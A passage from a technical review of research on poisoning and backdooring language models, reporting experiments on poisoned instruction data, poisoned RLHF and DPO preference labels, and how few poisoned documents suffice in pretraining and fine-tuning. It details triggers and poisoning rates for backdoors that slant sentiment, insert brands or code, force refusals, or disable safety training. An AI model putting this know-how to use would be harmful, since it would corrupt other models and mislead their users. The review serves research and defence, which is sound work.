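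The backdoors mostly survived further training on another of the four datasets. In ten of the twelve combinations, the attack success rate (ASR) rose, or fell by about 8 points at most. In the other two, it fell from 99.31% to 78.90% for a film-review backdoor after training on hate speech, and from 88.49% to 73.89% for an emotion backdoor after training on film reviews. Xu and colleagues call none of these decreases significant, but a 20-point fall is not trivial.

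Preference training before the attack gave some protection. The attack success rate on hate speech was 83.3% for the base version of Llama 2 70B and 45.6% for the chat version. On film reviews, the chat version's rate was still 76.3%.

The target output can be text other than a label. Xu and colleagues also made Llama 2 7B produce fixed toxic strings in 92.8% and 95.8% of cases. Strings of near-random characters worked about as well, so the model could learn even meaningless outputs.

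### A changed sentiment

An attacker who wants to slant what a chatbot writes about a subject needs a different answer for each question, whereas a label or a fixed string can be reused. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) used another language model to write those answers. They gave it questions about a topic and asked for a subtle slant. The training data included the questions and the slanted answers but not the request for a slant.

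They assumed an attacker who could be a data annotator or dataset publisher but had no control over training. They attacked Alpaca 7B, a version of Meta's Llama fine-tuned on 52,000 machine-written examples, by replacing 520 (1%) of those examples. They then asked the model 200 new questions on each topic and used ChatGPT to classify the sentiment of its answers. The table shows the share classified as negative.

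| Model and condition | Joe Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Alpaca | 0.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Clean Alpaca, asked openly for the slant | 11.0% | 21.0% | 25.5% |
| Alpaca trained on slanted answers to random questions | 10.5% | 34.5% | 22.0% |
| Alpaca trained on slanted answers about the topic | 44.5% | 72.0% | 32.0% |
| The model that wrote the poison, asked openly for the slant | 44.0% | 76.5% | 34.0% |

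The poisoned Alpaca followed a request that was absent from its prompt more reliably than the clean Alpaca followed one that was present. It did almost as well as the model that generated the poisoned data, which is about the best it could do by imitating that model. Yan and colleagues suggest that responses about abortion were harder to shift than those about OpenAI because pretraining data contain far more discussion of abortion.

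Even 26 poisoned examples raised the share of negative answers about Biden from 0% to 26%, and 52 raised it to 40%. Using more than 520 had no further effect, probably because some questions ask for plain facts or for a politician's achievements, which leave little room for criticism. Poisoning the model to answer positively had less effect on topics where the clean model was already favourable. The share of positive answers rose from 82.5% to 93.0% for Biden and from 35.5% to 73.0% for abortion.

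The quality of answers about Biden, as scored by GPT-4, fell from 7.3 to 5.3 out of 10. The model that wrote the poisoned data showed a similar drop when asked for slanted answers, so the bias itself seems to be the cause. The quality of answers to general questions barely changed.

### Inserted content

Shu and colleagues made models mention a chosen item, such as a brand name, in their answers. Their method, AutoPoison, leaves each instruction unchanged and uses another language model to write the poisoned response. The attacker can't see the victim model, and each response must be grammatical and still address the instruction. Shu and colleagues call this clean-label poisoning, although an open-ended question has no single correct answer to preserve.

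In the AutoPoison experiments, researchers poisoned 1% to 10% of a 52,000-example dataset with mentions of a brand and used it to fine-tune OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They counted how often the brand appeared in answers to about 15,000 human-written instructions from a different source. Mentions rose with the share of poisoned examples, and larger models learned the behavior more readily. Inserting the brand at random places in existing responses had a weaker effect. AutoPoison's responses also read more naturally, with a perplexity of 4.86, compared with 7.38 for the random insertions and 3.90 for clean data.

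An invented brand spread more than a famous one. The models also reproduced a web link exactly and presented it as a recipe or a travel video, depending on the question. Readers have little reason to suspect an item that fits the context so well.

Yan and colleagues found it harder to make a model insert something unrelated to the question. They trained Alpaca to add a harmless line to any Python code it wrote. The line appeared in 39.6% of answers to a standard set of programming problems, compared with 95.7% when the model that had written the poisoned data was explicitly asked to include it. The attack had no effect until 0.5% of the training data was poisoned, ten times the lowest rate that shifted sentiment. Yan and colleagues think the line was hard to learn because it could go anywhere in the code. It appeared in only 3.0% of answers about Java, so the model had largely learned to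 add it only to Python code. The model's score on the programming problems did not fall.

### Refusal

Safety training teaches chat models to decline some requests, and an attacker can make them decline harmless ones too. Shu and colleagues poisoned the same dataset with responses that explain why the assistant cannot help. They counted a success only when the model refused and gave a reason, since a bare refusal would look like a fault. The poisoned models produced new excuses to suit the question. One declined to name the largest US state on the grounds that it could not browse the internet.

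A stock refusal with no specific reason did worse by this measure. As its share of the training data grew, the models learned to repeat it and so gave fewer refusals with reasons.

Refusal gives the attacker less say over content than an inserted advertisement does, but it can deny a user the whole answer. It is also easier to plant reliably than a change of sentiment. Li and colleagues compared target outputs using the same single-token trigger on four chat models, with an attacker who controlled training:

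| Target output | ASR without the trigger | ASR with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentiment label | 47.83% to 57.08% | 100% |
| Changed sentiment in free text | 1.10% to 4.12% | 65.00% to 92.30% |
| Refusal | 0.00% to 2.50% | 91.50% to 94.50% |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 9.09% to 57.92% | 86.87% to 90.91% |

About half of the inputs got the fixed label even without the trigger, whereas the trigger caused nearly all the refusals. How hard an output is to plant seems to depend more on how uniform it is than on how much control it gives the attacker. Refusals are much alike, while a slanted answer has to vary with the question.

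### A general instruction obeyed on condition

Yan and colleagues treat the slanted answers and the inserted code as instances of one scheme, virtual prompt injection, which is the VPI attack mentioned earlier. The attacker chooses a set of inputs $\mathcal{X}_t$, such as all questions about a politician, and an instruction $p$, the virtual prompt. The poisoned model $M$ should then behave as follows:

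$$M(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the response to } x \oplus p & \text{if } x \in \mathcal{X}_t \\ \text{the response to } x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The attacker never places $p$ in the user's input or in the training data. The model learns the effect of $p$ from how the poisoned answers differ from ordinary ones. This form offers the most control because $p$ can in principle be anything a person could write in a prompt. The same method also has benign uses, such as making a model reason step by step whenever it is given a reasoning problem.

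The experiments support only part of that generality. Yan and colleagues tested two kinds of attack, steering sentiment and inserting one line of code. The large gap for code shows that a model may follow a virtual prompt much less reliably than a real one. They expect complicated instructions, or conditions with unclear boundaries, to be harder to learn, but they did not test this systematically.

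Yan and colleagues say that VPI is, strictly speaking, a "targeted poisoning attack", because the trigger is the subject of the question rather than something added to it. VPI still counts as a backdoor in this report, like the other topic-triggered attacks described earlier.

As tested, AutoPoison falls outside the definition of a backdoor. Shu and colleagues drew their poisoned instructions at random, so no phrase or topic separates poisoned inputs from clean ones, and the brand can turn up in an answer to almost anything. Yan and colleagues therefore call the attack indiscriminate. A tester could find it by reading enough ordinary answers, though a benchmark that scores only correctness might miss it.

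The two methods differ mainly in which questions receive altered answers, so an AutoPoison attacker who altered answers on only one subject would have planted a backdoor. In the table of sentiment results, 44.5% of answers about Biden were negative when the slant was concentrated on questions about him, compared with 10.5% when it was spread over random questions.

### What success depends on

Raghuram and colleagues varied the details of the attack in 2024, mostly with a FLAN-T5 model of 80 million parameters that classified the sentiment of reviews. As described earlier, a trigger planted at the end of reviews was much less effective elsewhere. Planting it after the tenth word made the backdoor depend less on position. The ASR was 84.87% when the trigger appeared there, 96.60% at the end of a review and 95.72% at the start. They suspect the ASR was lower after the tenth word because a phrase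 dropped into the middle of a sentence reads as a non sequitur. Moving randomly placed triggers to the nearest sentence boundary raised the ASR from 63.82% to 97.37%, which fits that explanation.

How well a partial trigger worked depended on which words remained. With a four-word phrase, leaving out the last word gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 90.68% on short film reviews, while leaving out the adjective gave 64.47%. On the three other review datasets, the same partial phrases gave between 17.75% and 56.41%. Xu and colleagues found that much less of the trigger was needed when they encoded the poisoned instruction as a near-random string. Even a tenth of the string could give a high ASR, probably because even a fragment of such a string is rare in clean data.

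Synonyms of a trigger word activate a backdoor less reliably than Raghuram and colleagues' summary implies. They list "solemnly" as an effective substitute for "seriously" in one trigger, but its attack success rate was 16.34%, compared with 97.48% for "earnestly", so an attacker would have to test each synonym.

The backdoor usually weakened when the domain changed. After poisoning on short film reviews, the small model had an ASR of 72.94% on long film reviews, 84.97% on restaurant and service reviews and 77.47% on product reviews. A FLAN-T5 model with 780 million parameters reached 99.56% on the original type of review but only 34.56% to 36.71% on the others. Wan and colleagues' poison carried over to new tasks when they spread it over many training tasks, so the use of a single dataset may explain the weaker transfer. However, Xu and colleagues reported wide transfer from one dataset,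 perhaps because their trigger replaced the task instruction itself.

Flipping the labels made the attack much more effective, as it had for Wan and colleagues. With 17 dirty-label examples, the small model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% on short film reviews and at least 94.37% on the other datasets. The clean-label attack needed 181 examples for a similar ASR on short film reviews, and it transferred less well to the other datasets. Raghuram and colleagues say that dirty-label attacks need at least 25 times fewer poisoned examples, but on short film reviews the ratio is closer to 11. With seven flipped examples, which is about 25 times fewer than 181, the ASR dropped to about 40%.

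The effect of model size is less clear. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) repeats Wan and colleagues' finding that larger models seemed easier to poison. That held for their sentiment labels, where the 3-billion-parameter model had more than double the error rate of the 770-million-parameter model. But when they tried to break every task, the smallest model lost 36.9 points and the largest lost 25.0. Shu and colleagues' middle-sized model learned to refuse fastest. Yan and colleagues saw little change in sentiment steering between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and found it harder to train the larger model to insert code. Larger models may learn consistent patterns faster and also be better at ignoring patterns that look like noise, which would fit most of these results.

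### Newer models

In 2023, Yan and colleagues also attacked a commercial model, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service to poison GPT-3.5 Turbo. The poisoned model gave negative answers about Biden 29% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the clean model. On Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, Li and colleagues' single-token trigger produced refusals in 91.59% of cases and changed the sentiment in 85.26%. In both studies, the researchers had more access than an anonymous contributor to a dataset would have.

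The most recent evidence comes from Wen and colleagues, whose length triggers worked on Qwen-3 and Phi-4 and also required altering only the responses. Their attacks also extended the range of outputs to include leaks of a model's system prompt or a conversation. In these cases the attacker specifies only an action and could not have written the leaked text in advance.

These experiments show that newer open models can still learn backdoors from altered responses. But they don't repeat the 2023 attacks under the same conditions, so they can't show whether models have become easier or harder to poison. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments are more relevant to the separate question of how much poisoned data an attack needs.

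## Poisoned preference data and reward models

An attacker who poisons instruction data writes the response that the model will imitate. An annotator who supplies preference data usually has less control, because a model writes both candidate responses and the annotator only marks which is better. That choice also affects the finished model's output less directly.

### From a comparison to a changed model

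The older route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After instruction tuning, annotators write prompts, the model gives two responses to each, and the annotators mark the better one. Each comparison is a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. The developer then trains the reward model $r$ by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\left(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

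The loss falls as the preferred response's score rises above the other's. Finally, the language model $\pi$ writes its own responses to a set of prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL term measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

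An attacker can poison preference data at the annotation step by adding the trigger to a prompt and marking the worse response as better. Only the reward model trains on that label. In the last step, the language model writes new responses and the reward model scores them, and the attacker cannot set those scores. The attack therefore works only if the reward model learns to score worse responses higher when the trigger is present, and if those scores then change what the language model writes.

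A slight reversal is not enough for the second round. The exact solution to the last objective makes $\pi(y \mid x)$ proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so the odds of a harmful response $y_h$ against a refusal $y_s$ are

$$\frac{\pi(y_h \mid x)}{\pi(y_s \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s \mid x)}\; e^{(r(x,y_h) - r(x,y_s))/\beta}.$$

If the refusal starts out 1,000 times as probable, the harmful response must score about 6.9β higher before the two are equally likely. PPO only approximates this solution. It can reinforce a harmful response only if the model writes one, and it can tie that response to the trigger only if some prompts at this stage contain the trigger.

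### A trigger that switches off safety training

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tried to plant a trigger word that would make a safety-trained model comply with any harmful request. They used about 42,500 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to make models harmless. In a random subset, they added the word to the end of the prompt and swapped the preferred and rejected responses. They attacked Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

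The reward models were easy to corrupt. The table shows how often they gave the safer response the higher score.

| Comparisons poisoned | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

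Poisoning 212 comparisons (0.5%) was enough to make both models favour the more harmful response in most pairs. The scores levelled off near 28% because an unpoisoned 7B reward model already disagrees with the annotators on about 27% of pairs, so reversing all its judgements would give about 27% accuracy. With 5% of comparisons poisoned, the reversal was nearly complete. More poison also widened the gap between the two scores, which matters for the next step. Six other triggers, one of them a single token, gave similar results.

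Backdooring the language models took about ten times as much poisoned data as backdooring the reward models. Rando and Tramèr ran PPO with the poisoned 7B reward models, tested the resulting language models on 224 prompts with and without the trigger, and scored the responses with an unpoisoned reward model. The backdoor appeared in both sizes of language model when 5% of the comparisons (about 2,100) were poisoned, and it was stronger at 10%. Responses to prompts without the trigger stayed as harmless as before. Poisoning 3% was enough if PPO ran for two passes, though the backdoor was then weaker. It was also enough if all the poisoned data concerned one topic, murder, but that backdoor had limited effect on other topics. Rando and Tramèr conclude that model size does not affect robustness, but two sizes less than a factor of two apart are weak evidence for that.

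They also attribute the backdoor's generality to reinforcement learning, because supervised training on the same poisoned data did not produce a backdoor that worked on new harmful prompts. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, did produce one with supervised training. They poisoned 2% of 4,500 refusal examples, and before any preference training the model complied with over 90% of unseen harmful questions when the trigger was present. Their poisoned examples contained outright harmful answers, whereas the rejected responses in Anthropic's data are sometimes only a little worse than the preferred ones. The results may therefore differ because of the poisoned text rather than the training method.

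Rando and Tramèr left the poisoned data in the supervised stage that came before reward modelling, but they say the attack also works when that stage is clean. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned only the reward model's data, at 5%, and got an attack success rate (ASR) near zero on Qwen3 1.7B. However, they describe that model as entirely resistant to attacks through PPO, even when the supervised stage is also poisoned, so it remains open whether the attack works on larger models when that stage is clean.

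### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, with no separate reward model. It uses the exact solution above in reverse. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Substituting this into the reward model's loss gives

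$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(h), \qquad h = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}.$$

The margin $h$ measures how far training has shifted the model towards $y^+$ and away from $y^-$. Swapping the two responses changes $h$ to $-h$. With $g = \nabla \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y^- \mid x)$, the gradients are

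$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{correct}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-h)\, g, \qquad \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{swapped}} = +\beta\, \sigma(h)\, g.$$

The swap reverses the direction of the update and changes its size. At the start of training, $h$ is 0 and both kinds of pair have a weight of 0.5. Once the model has learned to prefer the safe response, with $h = 3$ for example, a correct pair has a weight of 0.05 and a swapped pair 0.95. Swapped pairs therefore have the most influence where they contradict what the model has learned. Since $\sigma(h) + \sigma(-h) = 1$, each swap shifts the gradient by exactly $\beta g$. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) notes that this shift does not depend on the model's weights in the setting it analyses, which uses simplified models whose log-probabilities are linear in the weights apart from a normalising term. In a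 real language model, $g$ changes during training.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, used the margin $h$ to choose which pairs to poison. They trained a model on clean data, ranked the pairs by $h$, then added a trigger to the highest-ranked pairs and swapped their preferred and rejected responses. When they chose pairs at random, they had to poison about 4% to 5% of the data for the attack on DPO to work, much as with PPO. They report that 0.5% was enough when they selected pairs by $h$.

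That figure depends on long training. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2 7B's triggered responses from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, 0.5% selected poison scored 3.42 and 4% random poison scored 3.43. After two passes, the scores were 2.09 and 2.45, and 0.5% random poison was only slightly less harmful than the selected poison, scoring 1.99. The attacker also needs a clean-trained copy of the victim model or a good substitute. The top 0.5% of pairs for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B overlapped by 22%, but Llama 2 7B shared almost none with either. Choosing the most harmful pairs had made little difference to Rando and Tramèr's reward models. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two rounds of learning protect it from this kind of selection.

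More recent results show a wider gap between RLHF and DPO. On Qwen3 1.7B, where poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had failed, Sanderson and colleagues reached an ASR of 92.8% by poisoning 1.5% of the DPO data, and 100% by poisoning 2%. They chose the poisoned pairs at random and kept the supervised stage clean. Theoretical work has not settled which method is more susceptible. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) compares the two mathematically, but only for linear and log-linear models.

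A model can also learn a poisoned preference that has little effect on what it writes. The margin $h$ compares two given responses, so it can grow while both remain unlikely. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the DPO pairs favoured a negative stance towards AI when the prompt was about AI. Success rates on new prompts were low, which suggests that the preference carried over only partly to the text the models wrote.

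### PoisonBench: 22 models compared

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, ran two attacks on 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained with DPO. In *content injection*, GPT-4o-mini rewrote preferred responses to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. These made up 3% of Anthropic's full preference dataset, or about 4,800 pairs. In *alignment deterioration*, the team swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 5% of UltraFeedback, or about 3,100 pairs. UltraFeedback scores responses separately for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following, and the team chose pairs whose responses were similar in overall quality but differed in the trait they wanted to damage. The trigger in both attacks was a short, ordinary question at the end of the prompt.

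The effect of content injection varied widely between models. On average across the four targets, the trigger raised the share of responses that mentioned the target by 0.67 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9B and 81.90 in Qwen-1.5-14B. Alignment deterioration worked on every model, but it reduced helpfulness more than honesty. Helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points on a reward model's scale, while honesty never fell by more than 12.

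Larger models were not consistently safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, content injection rose from 7.95 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 78.27 at 14 billion, then fell to 54.03 at 32 billion. In Llama 2, it fell from 66.87 at 7 billion to 11.97 at 13 billion. The loss of helpfulness in Qwen-2.5 grew steadily with size, but larger models also had higher helpfulness scores before poisoning. As a share of those scores, the loss was 78% at 0.5 billion parameters and 82% at 14 billion.

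These rankings also depend on the trigger. With the ordinary question as the trigger, poisoning increased mentions of Tesla in Llama-3-8B by only 5.61 points. The same amount of poison increased them by 93.62 points when the trigger was an unrelated phrase. A low score in the main experiment may therefore mean only that the model had trouble learning the trigger.

Fu and colleagues report a log-linear relation between poisoning rate and effect, and they conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model's behaviour dramatically. Their own equations suggest otherwise. For mentions of Tesla by Llama-3-8B, the fit is

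$$\ln f = 143.37\,r - 7.41,$$

where $f$ is the share of responses with the mention and $r$ is the poisoning rate. Each extra percentage point of poison multiplies $f$ by about 4.2. Starting from 0.06%, that gives 0.25% at a rate of 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. A little poison does almost nothing on this curve, and the effect then grows very quickly. The fit cannot hold much beyond 5%, since $f$ would pass 100%.

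The choice of preference algorithm mattered much less than whether the poison was in the preference data or the supervised training data. In a test on Llama-2-7B, the average damage was 29.96 points with DPO and 22.69 with IPO, a variant that limits overfitting. A variant designed for randomly mislabelled pairs hardly helped, at 28.59. Moving the poison to supervised training raised content injection from 3.59 to 86.40 points in Phi-2 and from 42.52 to 95.33 in Llama-3-8B, which fits the idea that a model learns more readily from a response it imitates than from a comparison.

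Fu and colleagues produced an inductive trigger of the kind described earlier, one that was absent from the training data. They marked clean pairs with the year 2022 or 2023 and poisoned pairs with 2024 or 2025. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for prompts marked 2020 to 2023 and about 27 for 2024 and 2025. For 2026 and 2027, which were not in the training data, the scores were 28 and 32. *GREAT* (2025) also studies triggers that generalise beyond the poisoned examples, using emotional wording in RLHF data.

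### Could an attacker control enough annotations?

Labeling the roughly 2,100 comparisons in Rando and Tramèr's successful attack would take only about 35 hours at one a minute. The difficulty is getting one attacker's labels to make up 5% of the dataset, which they say might be impractical. This is most plausible where a developer relies on a few annotators or one small contractor.

Rando and Tramèr also assume that the same annotator writes the prompt and judges the responses, as in Anthropic's original data collection. If different people do the two jobs, a malicious judge cannot add a trigger. Without a trigger, Pathmanathan and colleagues needed to poison about 25% of the data even when they selected which pairs to poison, and the result would not be a backdoor. Rando and Tramèr further assume that the developer reuses the prompts for PPO. Fresh prompts would keep the trigger out of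 that stage, so the language model would not be rewarded for responding to it.

Having several annotators judge each comparison would also help. Suppose three randomly assigned annotators judge every comparison, the majority decides, and the honest ones always agree. An attacker who controls a share $q$ of the annotators then decides a comparison with probability $3q^2 - 2q^3$. An attacker with 5% of the annotators would decide 0.7% of comparisons, and would need about 13.5% of the annotators to decide 5%. Real annotators often disagree about harmlessness, so the protection would be weaker, and using three annotators triples the cost of labelling. Searching the data for harmful text can't replace this check, because developers deliberately collect harmful prompts to train models to refuse them.

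The publisher of a preference dataset has none of these difficulties, since they control every pair. In PoisonBench's content injection, the attacker rewrites responses as well as choosing between them, and so is closer to a publisher than to an annotator. Some developers avoid preference labels in part of their training by rewarding answers that a program can check. This prevents attacks through preference labels in that part, but *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned data can plant a jailbreak backdoor in this kind of training too.

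Training on user feedback gives outsiders a way to influence a model. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied an attacker who can only write prompts and vote on the responses. The attacker prompts the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvotes the false one. In experiments, models with 7 billion parameters learned false claims this way and repeated them in new contexts. The attack worked with both DPO and KTO, a method that trains on single upvotes and downvotes instead of pairs. It has no secret trigger, but it works similarly to the topic-based attacks on instruction data. The poisoned feedback made up 200 of 2,000 training examples, a far larger share than one user could expect to supply to a popular chatbot.

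## How many poisoned examples are needed, and how they could enter training

Researchers long assumed that an attacker needs to poison a certain share of the training data, and most poisoning studies report their results as percentages. If so, large models should be hard to poison during pretraining, because an attacker who needs 0.1% of a trillion-token dataset would have to place a billion tokens in it.

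Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, gave their attacker exactly that budget. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, and put the poisoned documents at random places in the data. The attacker knew nothing about the model's design or its later training. They then used instruction tuning and DPO to turn each model into a chat assistant, and measured how much of each attack's effect remained.

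In three of the four attacks, a trigger made the model write gibberish, repeat its prompt word for word or comply with harmful requests. The fourth attack had no trigger, so it wasn't a backdoor. It made the model favour one product over another or make a false comparison, such as saying that California is larger than Texas.

All but one of the attacks survived the later training. The gibberish trigger worked on up to 100% of prompts, and without it the poisoned models wrote as fluently as clean ones. The prompt-repeating trigger leaked more text than a handwritten extraction prompt did on clean models, except at the smallest model size. The attack meant to make models comply with harmful requests failed, leaving the poisoned models no less safe than the clean ones. Its trigger still affected their output, often making it incoherent, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were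 too weak to learn the intended behaviour.

The researchers then reduced the amount of poison for the gibberish attack, which was the most effective. It still clearly worked when poison made up 0.001% of the training data, or one million tokens. But every model had trained on 100 billion tokens, so the experiment couldn't show whether the percentage of poison or the absolute amount mattered.

### 250 documents

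Souly and colleagues separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training data by keeping the number fixed while the clean data grew. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make good use of a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They ran each setting with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and three random seeds, for a total of 72 models trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

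Souly and colleagues used the backdoor described earlier, in which a short string makes the model write gibberish. They chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining. Compliance with harmful requests would not have shown whether the backdoor worked at that stage, since a model with no safety training continues harmful text anyway.

They measured success by perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$, it is

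$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the tokens were, on a geometric average, as likely as one choice in 20. Random tokens score far higher. Souly and colleagues counted a rise of more than 50 with the trigger as a success, because the text had by then visibly broken down.

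With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. The attack also worked at every size with 500 documents, but it failed with 100. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter model, at the same ratio of text to parameters, but the extra text gave it no visible protection.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the poisoning rate was

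$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%.$$

For the 600-million-parameter model, the same documents made up 0.0035% of 12 billion tokens. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the largest dataset would have had to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of this length.

The two studies agree fairly well once the poison is counted in tokens. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 168,000 tokens and worked with 420,000. Zhang and colleagues' attack clearly worked with a million tokens but not with 100,000. The comparison is rough because the documents differed in length and only Zhang and colleagues tested their models after further training.

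The backdoors, measured by a rise in perplexity, also appeared at similar points in training for models of different sizes, most consistently with 500 poisoned documents. At the same point in training, these models had seen the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text. The frequency rule roughly predicts this result, since clean text weakens a backdoor only if it contains the trigger. However, the rule describes a model that has fully learned its data, so it can't explain why 100 documents were too few.

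Average perplexity over 300 prompts can rise because most continuations turn into gibberish or because some become extremely improbable. It therefore doesn't measure the attack success rate (ASR), and "250 documents succeeded" doesn't mean that the trigger worked every time.

### A different behaviour

Gibberish is an easy target because almost any breakdown of the model counts as success. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German, which requires it to keep writing sensible text. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter model in the open Pythia family from its halfway point, with poisoned text mixed in. This was possible because Pythia's developers had published checkpoints, or saved copies of the weights, from throughout pretraining.

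In the experiments, the poisoning rate ranged from 0.1% to 5%. The attack success rate, here the share of continuations that changed language when the trigger was present, depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen and hardly at all on the poisoning rate.

Training updates a model's weights after each batch of examples. When many poisoned examples shared a batch, the model needed more of them in total. Souly and colleagues suggest that this is because a model has to make a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data before it learns the behaviour. Someone who plants text on the web would rarely get many documents into one batch, so they would seldom need the extra examples.

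A further test used batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, starting from checkpoints trained on 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text. Four poisoned batches gave a high attack success rate in every case, so a fourfold difference in earlier clean training had no clear effect. But each batch held 1,024 examples, so four batches contained about 4,100 poisoned examples, far more than 250. The number of poisoned examples needed seems to stay nearly constant as the clean data grows, but it varies with the behaviour and with how the examples are arranged.

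### Fine-tuning

The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples that the attack required. They summarised the results with a fitted formula,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}},$$

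where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, an ASR of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000.

The weak dependence on $n$ is more reliable than the exact counts. Souly and colleagues also planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The formula they fitted to those results gives 32 to 37 examples for an ASR of 80%, but the runs needed 50 to 90. GPT-3.5 Turbo also needed more examples than Llama to learn compliance with harmful requests. The reason is unclear because OpenAI doesn't publish how its service trains models.

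The Llama experiment did not test diluting the poisoned examples with a larger number of refusals. Souly and colleagues always included as many refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples, so nearly all of the added clean data consisted of harmless instructions. A developer's own safety data may contain thousands of refusals. These might teach the model to depend more precisely on the trigger, or they might make the backdoor harder to plant, and the experiment can't show which.

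The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, had a larger effect than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples in total, reducing GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% ASR from 20 to 90. The order of the data also mattered. Poison worked best on Llama when spread through the whole run. If it all came at the start, later clean examples mostly erased the backdoor. With all of it at the end, 20 poisoned examples were too few to plant the backdoor and 100 were enough, but even 100 had little effect if the learning rate had shrunk by then. An outside contributor can't choose the order, but a developer who shuffles the data will unintentionally spread the poison.

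### How far the result extends

Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, leaving open whether a more complicated one, such as an agent taking a harmful action in a particular situation, would need more poisoned examples. They also didn't show that a pretraining backdoor survives the full post-training that a commercial chat model goes through. Even continued pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

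The largest dataset in these experiments was 260 billion tokens, while commercial pretraining can use trillions. Developers may also train on many more than 20 tokens per parameter, and Souly and colleagues exceeded that ratio only for their two smallest models, where they doubled it. The required number of poisoned examples showed no sign of rising in their experiments, but these didn't reach commercial scale. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers find out what happens at that scale by planting harmless backdoors in their own large training runs and checking what remains at the end.

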